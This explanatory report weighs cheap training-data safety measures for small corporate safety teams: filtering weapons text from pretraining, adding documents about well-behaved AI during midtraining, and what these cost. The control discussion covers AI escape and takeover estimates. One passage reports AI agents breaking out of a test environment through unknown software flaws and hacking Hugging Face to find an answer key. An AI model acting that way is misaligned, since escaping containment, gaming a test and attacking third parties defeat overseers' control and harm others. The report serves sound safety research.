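# Cheap changes to AI training data as safety measures for developers that spend little on safety

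## Developers that spend little on safety, and the points at which training data can be changed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they know and some of how they behave from the text they train on, so a developer can change a model by changing that text. Researchers have proposed several such changes as safety measures: deleting material that would help someone build a weapon, labelling or rewriting harmful passages, changing how AI systems are portrayed, and adding specially written documents in which an AI behaves well. Part of their appeal is that they are cheap. Some AI companies may give safety only a few staff and a small share of their computing power, and measures that need more than this are of no use to them.

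### The ten-person safety team

*Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers, describes an imagined company of this kind. The company professes concern about AI risk but does not take seriously the danger that its own models might pursue aims nobody gave them. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have some freedom, because the company lets people do whatever they can manage to get done, but they have little influence and must make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

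Shlegeris places this company on a scale of developers. The most careful developers operate in the "safety case" regime, named after the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run. They aim for less than a 1% chance that their AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this. The rushed reasonable developer cares about the risk but is too hurried to act carefully. The rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The ten employees work for this kind of company. He also describes a regime of existential war, in which a developer is as willing to lose to its own AIs as to its enemy. A single careless company could lead the field, or several comparable companies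 could deploy powerful systems at once, some of them carelessly.

A measure is useful to the ten only if it takes little computing power, since they control perhaps 3% of the company's. It must also have low compliance overhead, meaning that it gives people outside the team almost no extra work, because the company will roll back anything that makes someone else's job harder. It can be complex as long as only the team has to deal with the complexity.

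Commenters on the essay disputed both tests. The one who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure to 3% reasoned that ten people among roughly a thousand researchers would get 1% of the computing power by headcount, and could get somewhat more because the company would have other reasons to want part of their work, such as monitoring how staff use its models. A critic also started from 1% but guessed nearer 0.3%, because safety teams are not heavy users of computing power and the company presumably values their work less than that of its other researchers. Another commenter thought that 3% would probably exceed what OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, a group set up to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, before withdrawing the offer.

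The critic did not think the compute figure mattered much, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of compute. The larger objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everybody else's workflow untouched, because production systems are complicated and, in a company of a thousand people, even finding out how something works means bothering a colleague. Shlegeris's side replied that the critic was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. The critic then allowed one exception, after-the-fact monitoring of internal use, which would slow some people down but not by much.

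Nobody in the exchange produced a measurement, so these are informed impressions from people who know different companies. The second objection is more serious for training data, because a team with no say over the text cannot change it, however much compute it has. A tenfold difference in compute only affects how many trial runs the team can do.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, compared the low-will company with better cases in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025). Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, with enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. Plan D is roughly the present world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the chance that AI systems take control from humans at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, and he has since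 raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. If these estimates are even roughly right, political will makes a large difference, and changes to training data are unlikely to make up for a lack of it. Measures that take little money or effort still matter most under Plan D, because companies there don't adopt the more demanding ones.

In a later Redwood Research essay, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few insiders with inexpensive techniques will be an important source of risk reduction, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also distinguishes two situations that "small safety budget" could describe. A reasonable developer in a hurry will choose the measures that reduce risk the most for the resources they use. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public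 or its own worried staff will choose whatever satisfies them, so a measure's chances also depend on how easy it is to explain, who happens to like it and whether outsiders can check it. A ten-person team may face either situation, so a measure must use few resources, but that may not be enough to get it adopted.

### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong (a discussion forum much used by AI safety researchers), defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developer intends, relative to the cost of building an unaligned one. This cost may include developers' time, computing power and lost performance, as well as money. If the tax were zero, no developer would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and if it took away all of the system's performance, alignment would be impossible in practice.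 Real cases presumably lie somewhere between.

The earliest use of "alignment tax" listed in Wiktionary is in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had already made the argument in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page now on the Alignment Forum that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) He compared a careful project with one that took every possible shortcut, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. The causes he listed included extra modules, properties that must hold in every part of a system, a longer approval process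 for each change, and deeper testing.

That estimate covers the whole job of aligning a very advanced system, so it doesn't apply to any single measure. The list of causes is still useful. A change to the training text adds no module to the finished product and imposes no rule on the engineers who build around it, but it does need approval and testing.

Christiano wrote that developers can become more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can make it smaller. Ten people without influence can do little to change developers' willingness, so they are left with making the tax smaller. Ouyang and colleagues gave the commercial reason for wanting a procedure with no tax in a 2022 paper: a tax gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable. The developers described above are the most likely to act on that incentive.

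### How a model is trained, and where its text can change

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its own in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage and how long each took, which makes the larger Olmo 3 model a convenient example. It has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

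Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and similar sources. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. By repeating this across the whole collection, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and chemistry. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 44 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The resulting model continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

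Midtraining follows pretraining. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller mix of text chosen for a purpose, commonly mathematics, code, and text laid out as instructions and answers. For Olmo 3, the mix was 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and the stage took about a day and a half. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that it has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than what comes after, that blends specialised text with ordinary text. In continued pretraining, by contrast, the developer typically switches entirely to specialised text.

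Liu and colleagues also gave models of up to a billion parameters different midtraining mixes, then trained each on specific tasks. When code made up 20% of the mix, the error on a later Python task fell from 2.174 to 1.888. A mix containing mathematics did not change it. They argue that midtraining helps when its text resembles what the model will train on next. They did not study documents about how an AI should behave, and their models were tiny by current standards, so the results are only suggestive about the effect of such documents.

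The remaining stages make up post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples, typically a request followed by a good answer, which teaches it to respond to a user instead of continuing the text. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which they supply pairs of answers and push the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, unlike in the earlier stages, the model generates the text itself. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days on post-training Olmo 3, roughly five of them on reinforcement learning, and later ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on a smaller set of chips to produce an improved version. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow a great deal, and companies with larger budgets may well give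 it a bigger share than it had in Olmo 3.

The possible changes to the text differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Removing | Altering | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Delete documents or words before the run begins | Label or rewrite harmful passages | Mix synthetic documents (text written by a model for training) into the collection |
| Midtraining | Keep the deleted subject out of the new mix | Label or rewrite passages in the mix | Include documents about how an AI should or does behave |
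| Supervised fine-tuning | Drop examples of bad answers | Correct the answers | Write examples of the conduct wanted |
| Reinforcement learning | No fixed text to delete, though developers can drop tasks | Change how the program scores attempts | Add new tasks |

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in a post on filtering pretraining text that once a model has learned something harmful, it is hard to remove that knowledge completely with the available methods without damaging the model's other abilities. Developers therefore need to delete harmful material from the pretraining text and keep filtering at every later stage, because a midtraining mix full of biology papers could put back what they had removed.

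Adding documents is more practical in midtraining than in pretraining, because the dataset is smaller. A billion tokens of synthetic documents would make up 1% of a midtraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, but about 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. A small team can produce enough documents to make up a noticeable share of the midtraining mix, but would struggle to do so for pretraining. Midtraining also happens later, so there is less training still to come that might overwrite the documents' effects. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's behaviour depends on the share of such documents or on when it is trained on them.

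Reinforcement learning offers the least opportunity to change training data. The developer can choose the tasks and the scoring, and mistakes in either can teach a model bad habits regardless of the documents it trained on earlier. A team that controls only those documents has to hope that their influence lasts through reinforcement learning.

### Two kinds of harm

These measures are meant to reduce two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, in which people do harm with a model's help. For example, someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training might get a chatbot to provide laboratory advice that an expert would refuse to give. In such cases the model does what its user asks.

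Misalignment risk is the risk that a model does harm by pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a recent example from July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents used previously unknown software flaws to break out of the isolated environment where they were taking a test, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned this motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), writing that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Under either account, no person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

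Deleting text about pathogens from the training data helps against misuse to the extent that users cannot extract what the model never learned, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the model would break out of a test environment. Documents that show an AI behaving well are meant to change what a model tends to do, and they leave its knowledge of pathogens available to anyone who can get past its refusals. Hacking skill is equally useful to a criminal user and a misbehaving model, but a company would probably be reluctant to remove it because much of it is ordinary programming.

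The distinction between misuse and misalignment also affects who inside the company will help. Shlegeris's ten employees worry about misalignment, which their colleagues don't take seriously. Any legal department can see that a model would cause a scandal if it helped somebody make a weapon, so the ten may find allies for a misuse measure that they would not find for a misalignment measure. People at the company could then mistake success on misuse for progress on misalignment.

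### Why training data looks suited to a small team

Data measures seem to fit Shlegeris's two tests unusually well. Filtering or adding documents happens during training and makes the finished model no more expensive to run, whereas a monitoring system must run for as long as the model does, and somebody has to read its alerts. Users have nothing to install, and engineers who build products on the model have no new procedure to follow. Most of the difficulty, such as deciding which documents count as dangerous or writing good synthetic ones, can stay inside the team, which is where Shlegeris wants complexity to go.

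Outsiders can also do part of the work. He expects far more people who worry about catastrophic risk to be outside a careless company than inside it, and he urges the outsiders to prepare research that the insiders can import. A published filter or a ready-made collection of documents is easy to hand over. Changes to training data are also hard for a company to reverse, because their effects are already in the model's parameters. A manager can switch off an irritating monitor, but would have to train the model again, or at least train it further, to undo a change in its training text.

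All of this is a hypothesis until someone measures the costs and effects. "Applied once" means once for each new pretraining run, and the ten-person team does not control that run. The team needs the people who do to apply its filter, and they have a schedule and benchmarks to meet, so the critic's point about workflows applies here. Changes are also hard to reverse. If a filter deletes too much ordinary chemistry, the company's model will be bad at chemistry until the next run, and the team will get the blame. Added documents may have no effect left by the end of post-training.

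The team would need to find these things out beforehand, on models much smaller than the one it wants to protect. Ettinger and colleagues did this, developing their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to one with 32 billion. They could at least check the larger model against a broad set of ability tests. A team of ten people with 0.3% of a company's computing power would also have to run its own tests for dangerous knowledge and bad conduct, and then persuade someone else to trust the result at a scale the team had never tried.

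## What a data measure costs, and who has to agree to it

Computing power is the easiest cost to calculate and, for most changes to training data, one of the smallest. A change can also take staff time and testing, weaken the finished model's abilities, delay the main training run or put it at risk, and require permission from whoever owns the data. These burdens fall on different people, so a measure that barely burdens the safety team may still burden its colleagues a good deal.

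### Costs to the team and to its colleagues

Staff time depends mostly on what other people have already prepared. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), led by the non-profit EleutherAI, combined a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological risks with a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into those to keep and those to delete. The classifier was trained largely on labelled papers released with WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. About 20,000 of these papers stand in for dangerous material, and 60,000 cover general biology. A language model wrote further examples. A team that wants to filter biology text can start from the same papers. For a subject without such a collection, it would need specialists to label documents, and a safety team of ten is unlikely to include them.

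Filtering training data can make a model less able, which affects everyone who uses or sells it. A microbiology textbook is useful for vaccine research as well as for the first steps towards a weapon, so deleting it affects both. *DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing dangerous knowledge during pretraining, points out that text that passes a filter still teaches some of the unwanted subject, and that a stricter filter removes more of that subject but also more of the abilities the developer wants to keep. The loss can be small. EleutherAI's word list removed about a tenth of the training text and did little harm to most benchmark scores, though a developer short of good text may still dislike losing that much.

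The main pretraining run occupies a company's best chips for weeks, and the people in charge of it will not want to postpone it for a late filter. They will also worry that a classifier may wrongly reject most of a useful source without anyone noticing until the finished model does badly on the subject. The team can avoid most of the delay by scoring the text before the run begins, and EleutherAI's word list needs only ordinary processors, which are in less demand.

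A team can also lose computing power that it has already been allocated. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a well-known researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. This is a single case, but ten people with little influence could hardly expect better treatment.

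Permission may be the hardest thing to get. A safety team needs the agreement of the people who assemble the training text and of whoever runs pretraining, and it may need the agreement of the company's lawyers too. EleutherAI says that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits give private companies reasons to keep the details of pretraining secret, so asking to read all the training text and keep a record of what it contains is sensitive even before the team proposes deleting anything.

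Some methods require more permission than others. A filter only reduces the set of files the pretraining team receives, but the method in *DETER* requires changes to the training program. After a chosen point, the program regularly interrupts ordinary training to take several steps that suppress the target subject, and it keeps separate running statistics for those steps. The engineers responsible for the run would have to accept new code in their most expensive process.

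### A worked example

The amount of computation a filter needs is easy to estimate with a few assumptions. Suppose the developer is pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters used to process any one token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.) As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, while scoring a token with a classifier takes about two because it needs no backward pass.

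Let N be the number of active parameters in the main model, s the number of parameters in the classifier, f the fraction of the text that the classifier reads, and D the number of tokens in the collection. The cost of filtering, as a share of the cost of the training run, is then:

(2 × s × f × D) ÷ (6 × N × D) = (s × f) ÷ (3 × N)

D cancels, so the share is the same for one trillion tokens as for fifteen trillion. It depends only on the classifier's size relative to the main model and the fraction of the text the classifier reads. The table gives the share for three filters.

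| Filter | Share of the training run | Part of a 3% budget used | Part of a 0.3% budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, reads 10% of the text | 0.013% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, reads everything | 0.13% | 4% | 44% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge, reads everything | 2.7% | 89% | about nine times the budget |

The last two columns compare these costs with the two estimates of what a small safety team controls. They assume the hardest case for the team, in which the training run uses all of the company's computing power and the team has to do the filtering with its own share over the same period. If the run uses only a tenth of the company's computing power, every figure in those columns falls tenfold and even the judge fits within the smaller estimate.

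The table also shows why running a cheap filter first saves money. If a word list picked out a tenth of the text and the 8-billion-parameter judge read only that tenth, the judge would cost 0.27% as much as the training run instead of 2.7%.

EleutherAI's experience is a rough check on the arithmetic. Its filter added less than 1% to the total number of operations. The main models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the classifier had about 0.4 billion and read only the documents that the word list had flagged, roughly a tenth of the total. With those numbers, the formula gives about 0.2%. This share is higher than in the first row of the table because the main model is smaller, and it shrinks as models grow, provided that the same small classifier still works well enough.

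The collection size cancels out only if the classifier reads the same text that the model trains on, but many developers gather much more text than they use. If the team had to score a raw collection five times larger than the final one, each figure would rise fivefold and the judge would cost about 13% as much as the run. The team should therefore ask to place its filter after the developer's own quality filters, which remove most of the raw material.

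Adding documents is even cheaper. For each version of a model, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about 340 million tokens of documents describing how AIs behave, or about 0.002% of an assumed 15 trillion pretraining tokens. That figure leaves out writing the documents, which also takes little compute. By the same rule of thumb, a model the same size as the one being trained needs about a third as many operations to write a token as it takes to train on that token. Even if the team threw away nine drafts in ten, writing and training together would take about 0.01% of the run's compute. The main expense is the time of the people who decide what the documents should contain and check that they do.

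### Testing a measure costs more than applying it

To find out what a filter does, a team needs two models that differ only in their training text. EleutherAI trained several models from scratch with identical settings, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, so it could attribute the differences between them to the filter. Without the unfiltered model, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could mean either that the filter worked or that the model is worse at everything. EleutherAI points out that some developers report filtering their text for safety without publishing how they did it, how much they removed, or a precise measure of the effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic also had to train models from scratch to test its filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological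 and nuclear weapons.

Applying the cheapest filter in the table costs 0.013% as much as the training run, but proving its effect at full size requires training a second model, which costs as much as the first. No company would give a team of ten the budget for this, so the team has to test on a smaller model.

A smaller test would train two models like EleutherAI's, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. EleutherAI trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens, so the pair would take about 0.5% of the operations needed to pretrain a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. This is nearly forty times the computation needed to apply the least demanding filter to the large model's data. If the main run uses a tenth of the company's computing power for the year, a team with 0.3% of that power could train about six such pairs, and a team with 3% could train about sixty.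 Six is not many, because the team would want to compare a strict filter with a mild one, repeat a run to see how much the results vary by chance, and start again if it found a mistake.

Experiments on pretraining data are expensive, slow and easy to get wrong, because a fault in the filter shows up only after a model has finished training on the filtered data. Tests of the trained model can also mislead. EleutherAI had to guard against models exploiting shortcuts in the WMDP questions, which would make them look more knowledgeable than they are.

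Documents that show how an AI should behave are cheaper to apply as a measure but take more work to test. EleutherAI's main test of dangerous knowledge was a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. OpenAI made three versions of its model, one with documents about well-behaved AIs, one with documents about badly behaved AIs and one with neither. It trained each version further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then ran two sets of multiple-choice questions, seven tests in conversation and two groups of tests in which the model acts as an agent. In one of the conversation tests, another model read the tested model's reasoning and looked for deception. A ten-person team could run a similar programme, but it would take much of the team's year.

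Independent researchers face the same costs with far less computing power. Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, studies how training before reinforcement learning can keep a model well behaved afterwards. It has access to Isambard, a British supercomputer with about 5,000 specialised chips that other research organisations also use. In a funding application, Geodesic listed about $500,000 worth of time on Nvidia H100 chips from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two grants totalling about $335,000. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the chip time comes to about 250,000 hours. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took up to 1.1 million chip-hours, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models.

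Kyle O'Brien, who works at Geodesic and was the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has said that when he and his colleagues pretrained models to test the effect of text about AI, they "had to use simple models given our compute budget at the time". Buying more computing power has raised other questions, such as whether a contract with a European data centre is riskier than one with an American data centre, and whether a small organisation should pay for a security certificate so that AI companies will one day trust it with access to their models. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has also risen 60% in a year, according to the Hindustan Times, so a fixed grant buys about five-eighths as many hours as before.

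Even a badly funded team inside a company may be better placed than outsiders. In a company with 500,000 chips, 0.3% is 1,500 chips running all year, more than the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. Outsiders can develop filters and document sets and test them on small models, but only insiders can check whether the results hold on anything close to the company's own model, so even a few trial runs by insiders are valuable.

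### Pretraining or midtraining

A team that can choose the training stage at which to apply a measure has to weigh how strongly the measure works against how easily the company can reverse it. If a pretraining filter removes too much, the developer has to either pretrain again or try to teach the missing subject later, and such a filter is meant to make the subject hard to restore. A developer has more text and more chips than most attackers, so the repair may succeed, but it would take time that the release schedule has not allowed for.

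With midtraining, the developer can keep a saved copy of the pretrained model. The team can train two branches from it, one with its documents and one without, compare them, and discard the first if it is worse. OpenAI says it studies midtraining because such measures are easier to "derisk" than changes to pretraining, which makes developers more likely to adopt them. Geodesic has moved away from full pretraining runs, partly because leading AI companies advised it that midtraining is easier to fit into their procedures.

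These two accounts agree, but they are not independent, because Tomek Korbak, the first author of OpenAI's post, also advises Geodesic and co-authored *Deep Ignorance*. Their agreement is good evidence of what one group of well-informed researchers believes companies will accept. It is weaker evidence about a company that takes little interest in safety, where the people in charge of midtraining may be as reluctant to agree as those in charge of pretraining. Other teams will also want space in the data mix for mathematics and code.

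Geodesic now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, a published model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 340 million tokens of documents takes roughly a nine-hundredth of the operations that EleutherAI needed to pretrain one 6.9-billion-parameter model. With the compute for one small pretraining experiment, a team could in principle try hundreds of document sets on a much more capable model, but in practice the post-training and testing after each attempt would use up most of the saving.

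Newcomers to midtraining often overlook the extra compute needed to preserve a model's earlier skills. According to O'Brien, safety researchers often train a model further on new documents alone, then struggle with a model that forgets those skills and writes incoherently. Researchers usually fix this by "replaying" some of the original text alongside the new. If the added documents make up a tenth of the mix, 340 million tokens of them require a stage of 3.4 billion tokens. This is about 0.02% of an assumed 15-trillion-token pretraining run, and the team can avoid the separate stage by adding its documents to a midtraining mix the company has already planned.

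More convenient changes may have weaker effects. OpenAI acknowledges that changes made earlier, during pretraining, might have effects on a model's behaviour that last better through reinforcement learning.

A filter against misuse has to begin in pretraining, while documents that show an AI behaving well, which are a measure against misalignment, can wait for midtraining. Permission for the filter is therefore harder to get, though the filter is likely to find more allies in the company. The documents need easier permission but have fewer people to argue for them. If the ten can win only one argument with the pretraining team, it should probably be the one for the filter.

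### Costs to people outside the company

Filters also affect people who have no say in them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers have used to remove hateful, abusive or sexual text from pretraining data. They ran them on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that mention people's gender or region of origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning people as cisgender, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans.

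The bias varies widely between filters. One trained classifier flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences, and another flagged 0.4% of the same sentences. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. The sexual word list did worst because it rejects any text containing one of its terms, whether the page is pornography or sex education.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure probably overstates the general rate of wrongful deletion. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the two students agreed with each other only moderately after correction for chance. All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a model built to detect harmful text flagged as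 toxic or stereotyped.

None of the four was a weapons filter, so the percentages do not apply to the measures discussed here, but word lists would probably have the same weakness. A list of pathogen names would presumably remove a lot of public-health writing from countries where those diseases are common, and the model would then know less about the health problems of people there. EleutherAI concluded from its benchmark results that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, but its general benchmarks would not reveal this kind of loss. A team can check for it with little effort by reading a few hundred of the deleted documents and noting who wrote them and about whom.

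The second objection is that others can use the same methods for censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that techniques for making models safe work equally well for this purpose, because nothing in the technique determines which information counts as harmful. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from training text and build lists of forbidden keywords, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has compiled a collection of approved text for training models. Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the text available in it has already passed through state censorship. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but with competition between different models, better auditing, public education and more reflection among researchers about how others might use their work.

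They rate filtering as the deepest form of control, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. They also rate it as the most expensive, but the worked example suggests that the expense is weak protection against misuse. Almost all of it is the cost of pretraining the model, which a large developer pays anyway. For a government that can give orders to such a developer, or an owner who wants certain opinions removed, a filter adds a few hundredths of a per cent to that cost.

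Publishing a keyword list for filtering out weapons material would probably add little to a censor's abilities, because such lists are old and simple, and the companies that Ball and Hackemann describe already have them. A trained classifier would add more, since it can recognise a subject even when the text avoids the obvious words, but the general method for building one is also public. The greater danger for the team may be inside its own company, where a manager could take a filter built to remove weapons instructions and use it to remove criticism of the firm. The team can make this harder by writing down what the filter is for, recording the share of text it deletes from each source, and letting someone outside the team inspect the record. This takes staff time, and the company's lawyers may object to the record.

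## Removing documents about weapons from the training text

Filtering out text about weapons is meant to prevent misuse. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety. Two experiments published in August 2025, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* and one by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured the effect of filtering by training models with and without the removed text.

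### From a subject to a filter

The team begins by deciding what the model should not know (the forget domain) and what it must still know (the retain domain). Examples make this boundary clearer than a definition does. EleutherAI took its examples from the papers released with WMDP, whose biology section covers six topics, including virology with both peaceful and military uses, the science of bioweapons, and genetic work on viruses. WMDP deliberately covers knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but harmless in itself, so that researchers could publish their results. Its general biology collection excludes papers with certain biosecurity keywords, so it contains few of the borderline cases that a real filter has to decide.

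The next step is a word list, which is quick to run over hundreds of millions of documents. EleutherAI had Llama 3.3 70B, a published language model, read 15,231 of the papers that stand in for dangerous material and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The same model then judged whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. EleutherAI kept a term only if the dangerous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags a document if it contains at least two of them. About 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents and about 91% of the midtraining documents were not flagged and needed no further check.

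A word list cannot distinguish a laboratory protocol from a newspaper article about an epidemic, so a classifier checks the documents that the list flags. For the classifier, EleutherAI trained ModernBERT-Large, a small published model that sorts text, on 198,184 examples. Most of the labelled text was scientific papers, so EleutherAI had a language model rewrite each dangerous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article to cover other formats. It also had Llama label about 75,000 of the flagged web pages, with instructions to treat borderline cases as dangerous. The classifier processes a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores too high.

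### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall is the share of the dangerous documents that a filter catches. Precision is the share of the documents it catches that are dangerous. A filter with low recall leaves dangerous text in the collection, and one with low precision removes useful text.

In a labelled test set, EleutherAI's word list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. More than a third of the test set was dangerous, and many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. Dangerous documents are much rarer in a real collection, so the share of flagged documents that are dangerous is presumably lower there. EleutherAI did not measure that share because labelling so many documents would have been too hard. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When a classifier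 checked the flagged documents and the filter discarded only those scoring above 0.5, the share removed fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was about right, roughly one in nine of the documents removed by the list alone was dangerous.

The classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and the filter discards those that score above a threshold the team sets. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. EleutherAI preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so for most of its experiments it set the threshold at 0.0105, which discarded about 5% of the midtraining documents. In effect, the filter discarded any document that the classifier gave even a 1% chance of being dangerous. The discarded documents included a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's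 question about how to protect software from reverse engineering. EleutherAI thinks that most of the deleted pages from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, were harmless.

The pretraining team will notice missing text, because it counts documents and watches benchmark scores. Only the safety team is likely to check whether dangerous text got through. The pretraining team, which has more influence, will therefore tend to push for a higher threshold for removal, and if the safety team gives way, the filter may remove little.

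*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the trade-off between missing dangerous documents and removing harmless ones. Its method confines what the model learns from dangerous text to a reserved set of parameters, which the developer later erases. In the paper's experiments, this method handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did, but it requires changes to the training program. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* addresses the same trade-off by removing single words or pieces of words instead of whole documents.

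Deleting documents shrinks the training text and changes its balance. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. EleutherAI trained its filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. In one version, it also filled the gap in the midtraining mix with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same. This is a cheap way to preserve the model's general scientific knowledge, and it needs no new text.

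EleutherAI estimates that the full pipeline used 0.83% as many operations as training one model, or 0.61% if the classifier reads only the midtraining text. About 70% of the larger figure went on preparing the classifier, mainly on having a language model write training examples. A team that filters a second collection for the same subject would not have to repeat this work. The share of chip time was much higher. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,600 or so needed to train one model. The chips were presumably idle or only lightly loaded for most of the run. At the same speed, filtering 15 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model would take between 1% and 2% of the training run's chip time, about a hundred times the share estimated by counting operations. A team with 0.3% of the company's computing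 power would have to make the program much more efficient before using it at that scale.

### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and put more work into comparing ways to score a document. They tried six methods, which the table groups by kind because several are variants of one another.

| Kind of method | How it scores a document | Cost |
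|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless, gives a score | Low enough to read the whole collection |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, judges the document against written rules | Too high to read the whole collection |
| Comparison of two models | The score is high if a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High, since it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
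| Word statistics (FastText) | A simple program learns which words and word pairs mark harmful text | Far below the small language model |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely the document mentions names from a list of concern | Lowest |

They had no labelled documents to compare the methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version of it without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. They measured each method's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. They left out name matching because it looks for only part of the harmful material. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier was second, at 0.94.

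The ranking did not hold in pretraining. Chen and colleagues scanned the whole collection with the fine-tuned classifier and tested two additions to it. Adding name matching brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step was worse than not filtering, because the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote, and that written rules capture harm less well than labelled examples.

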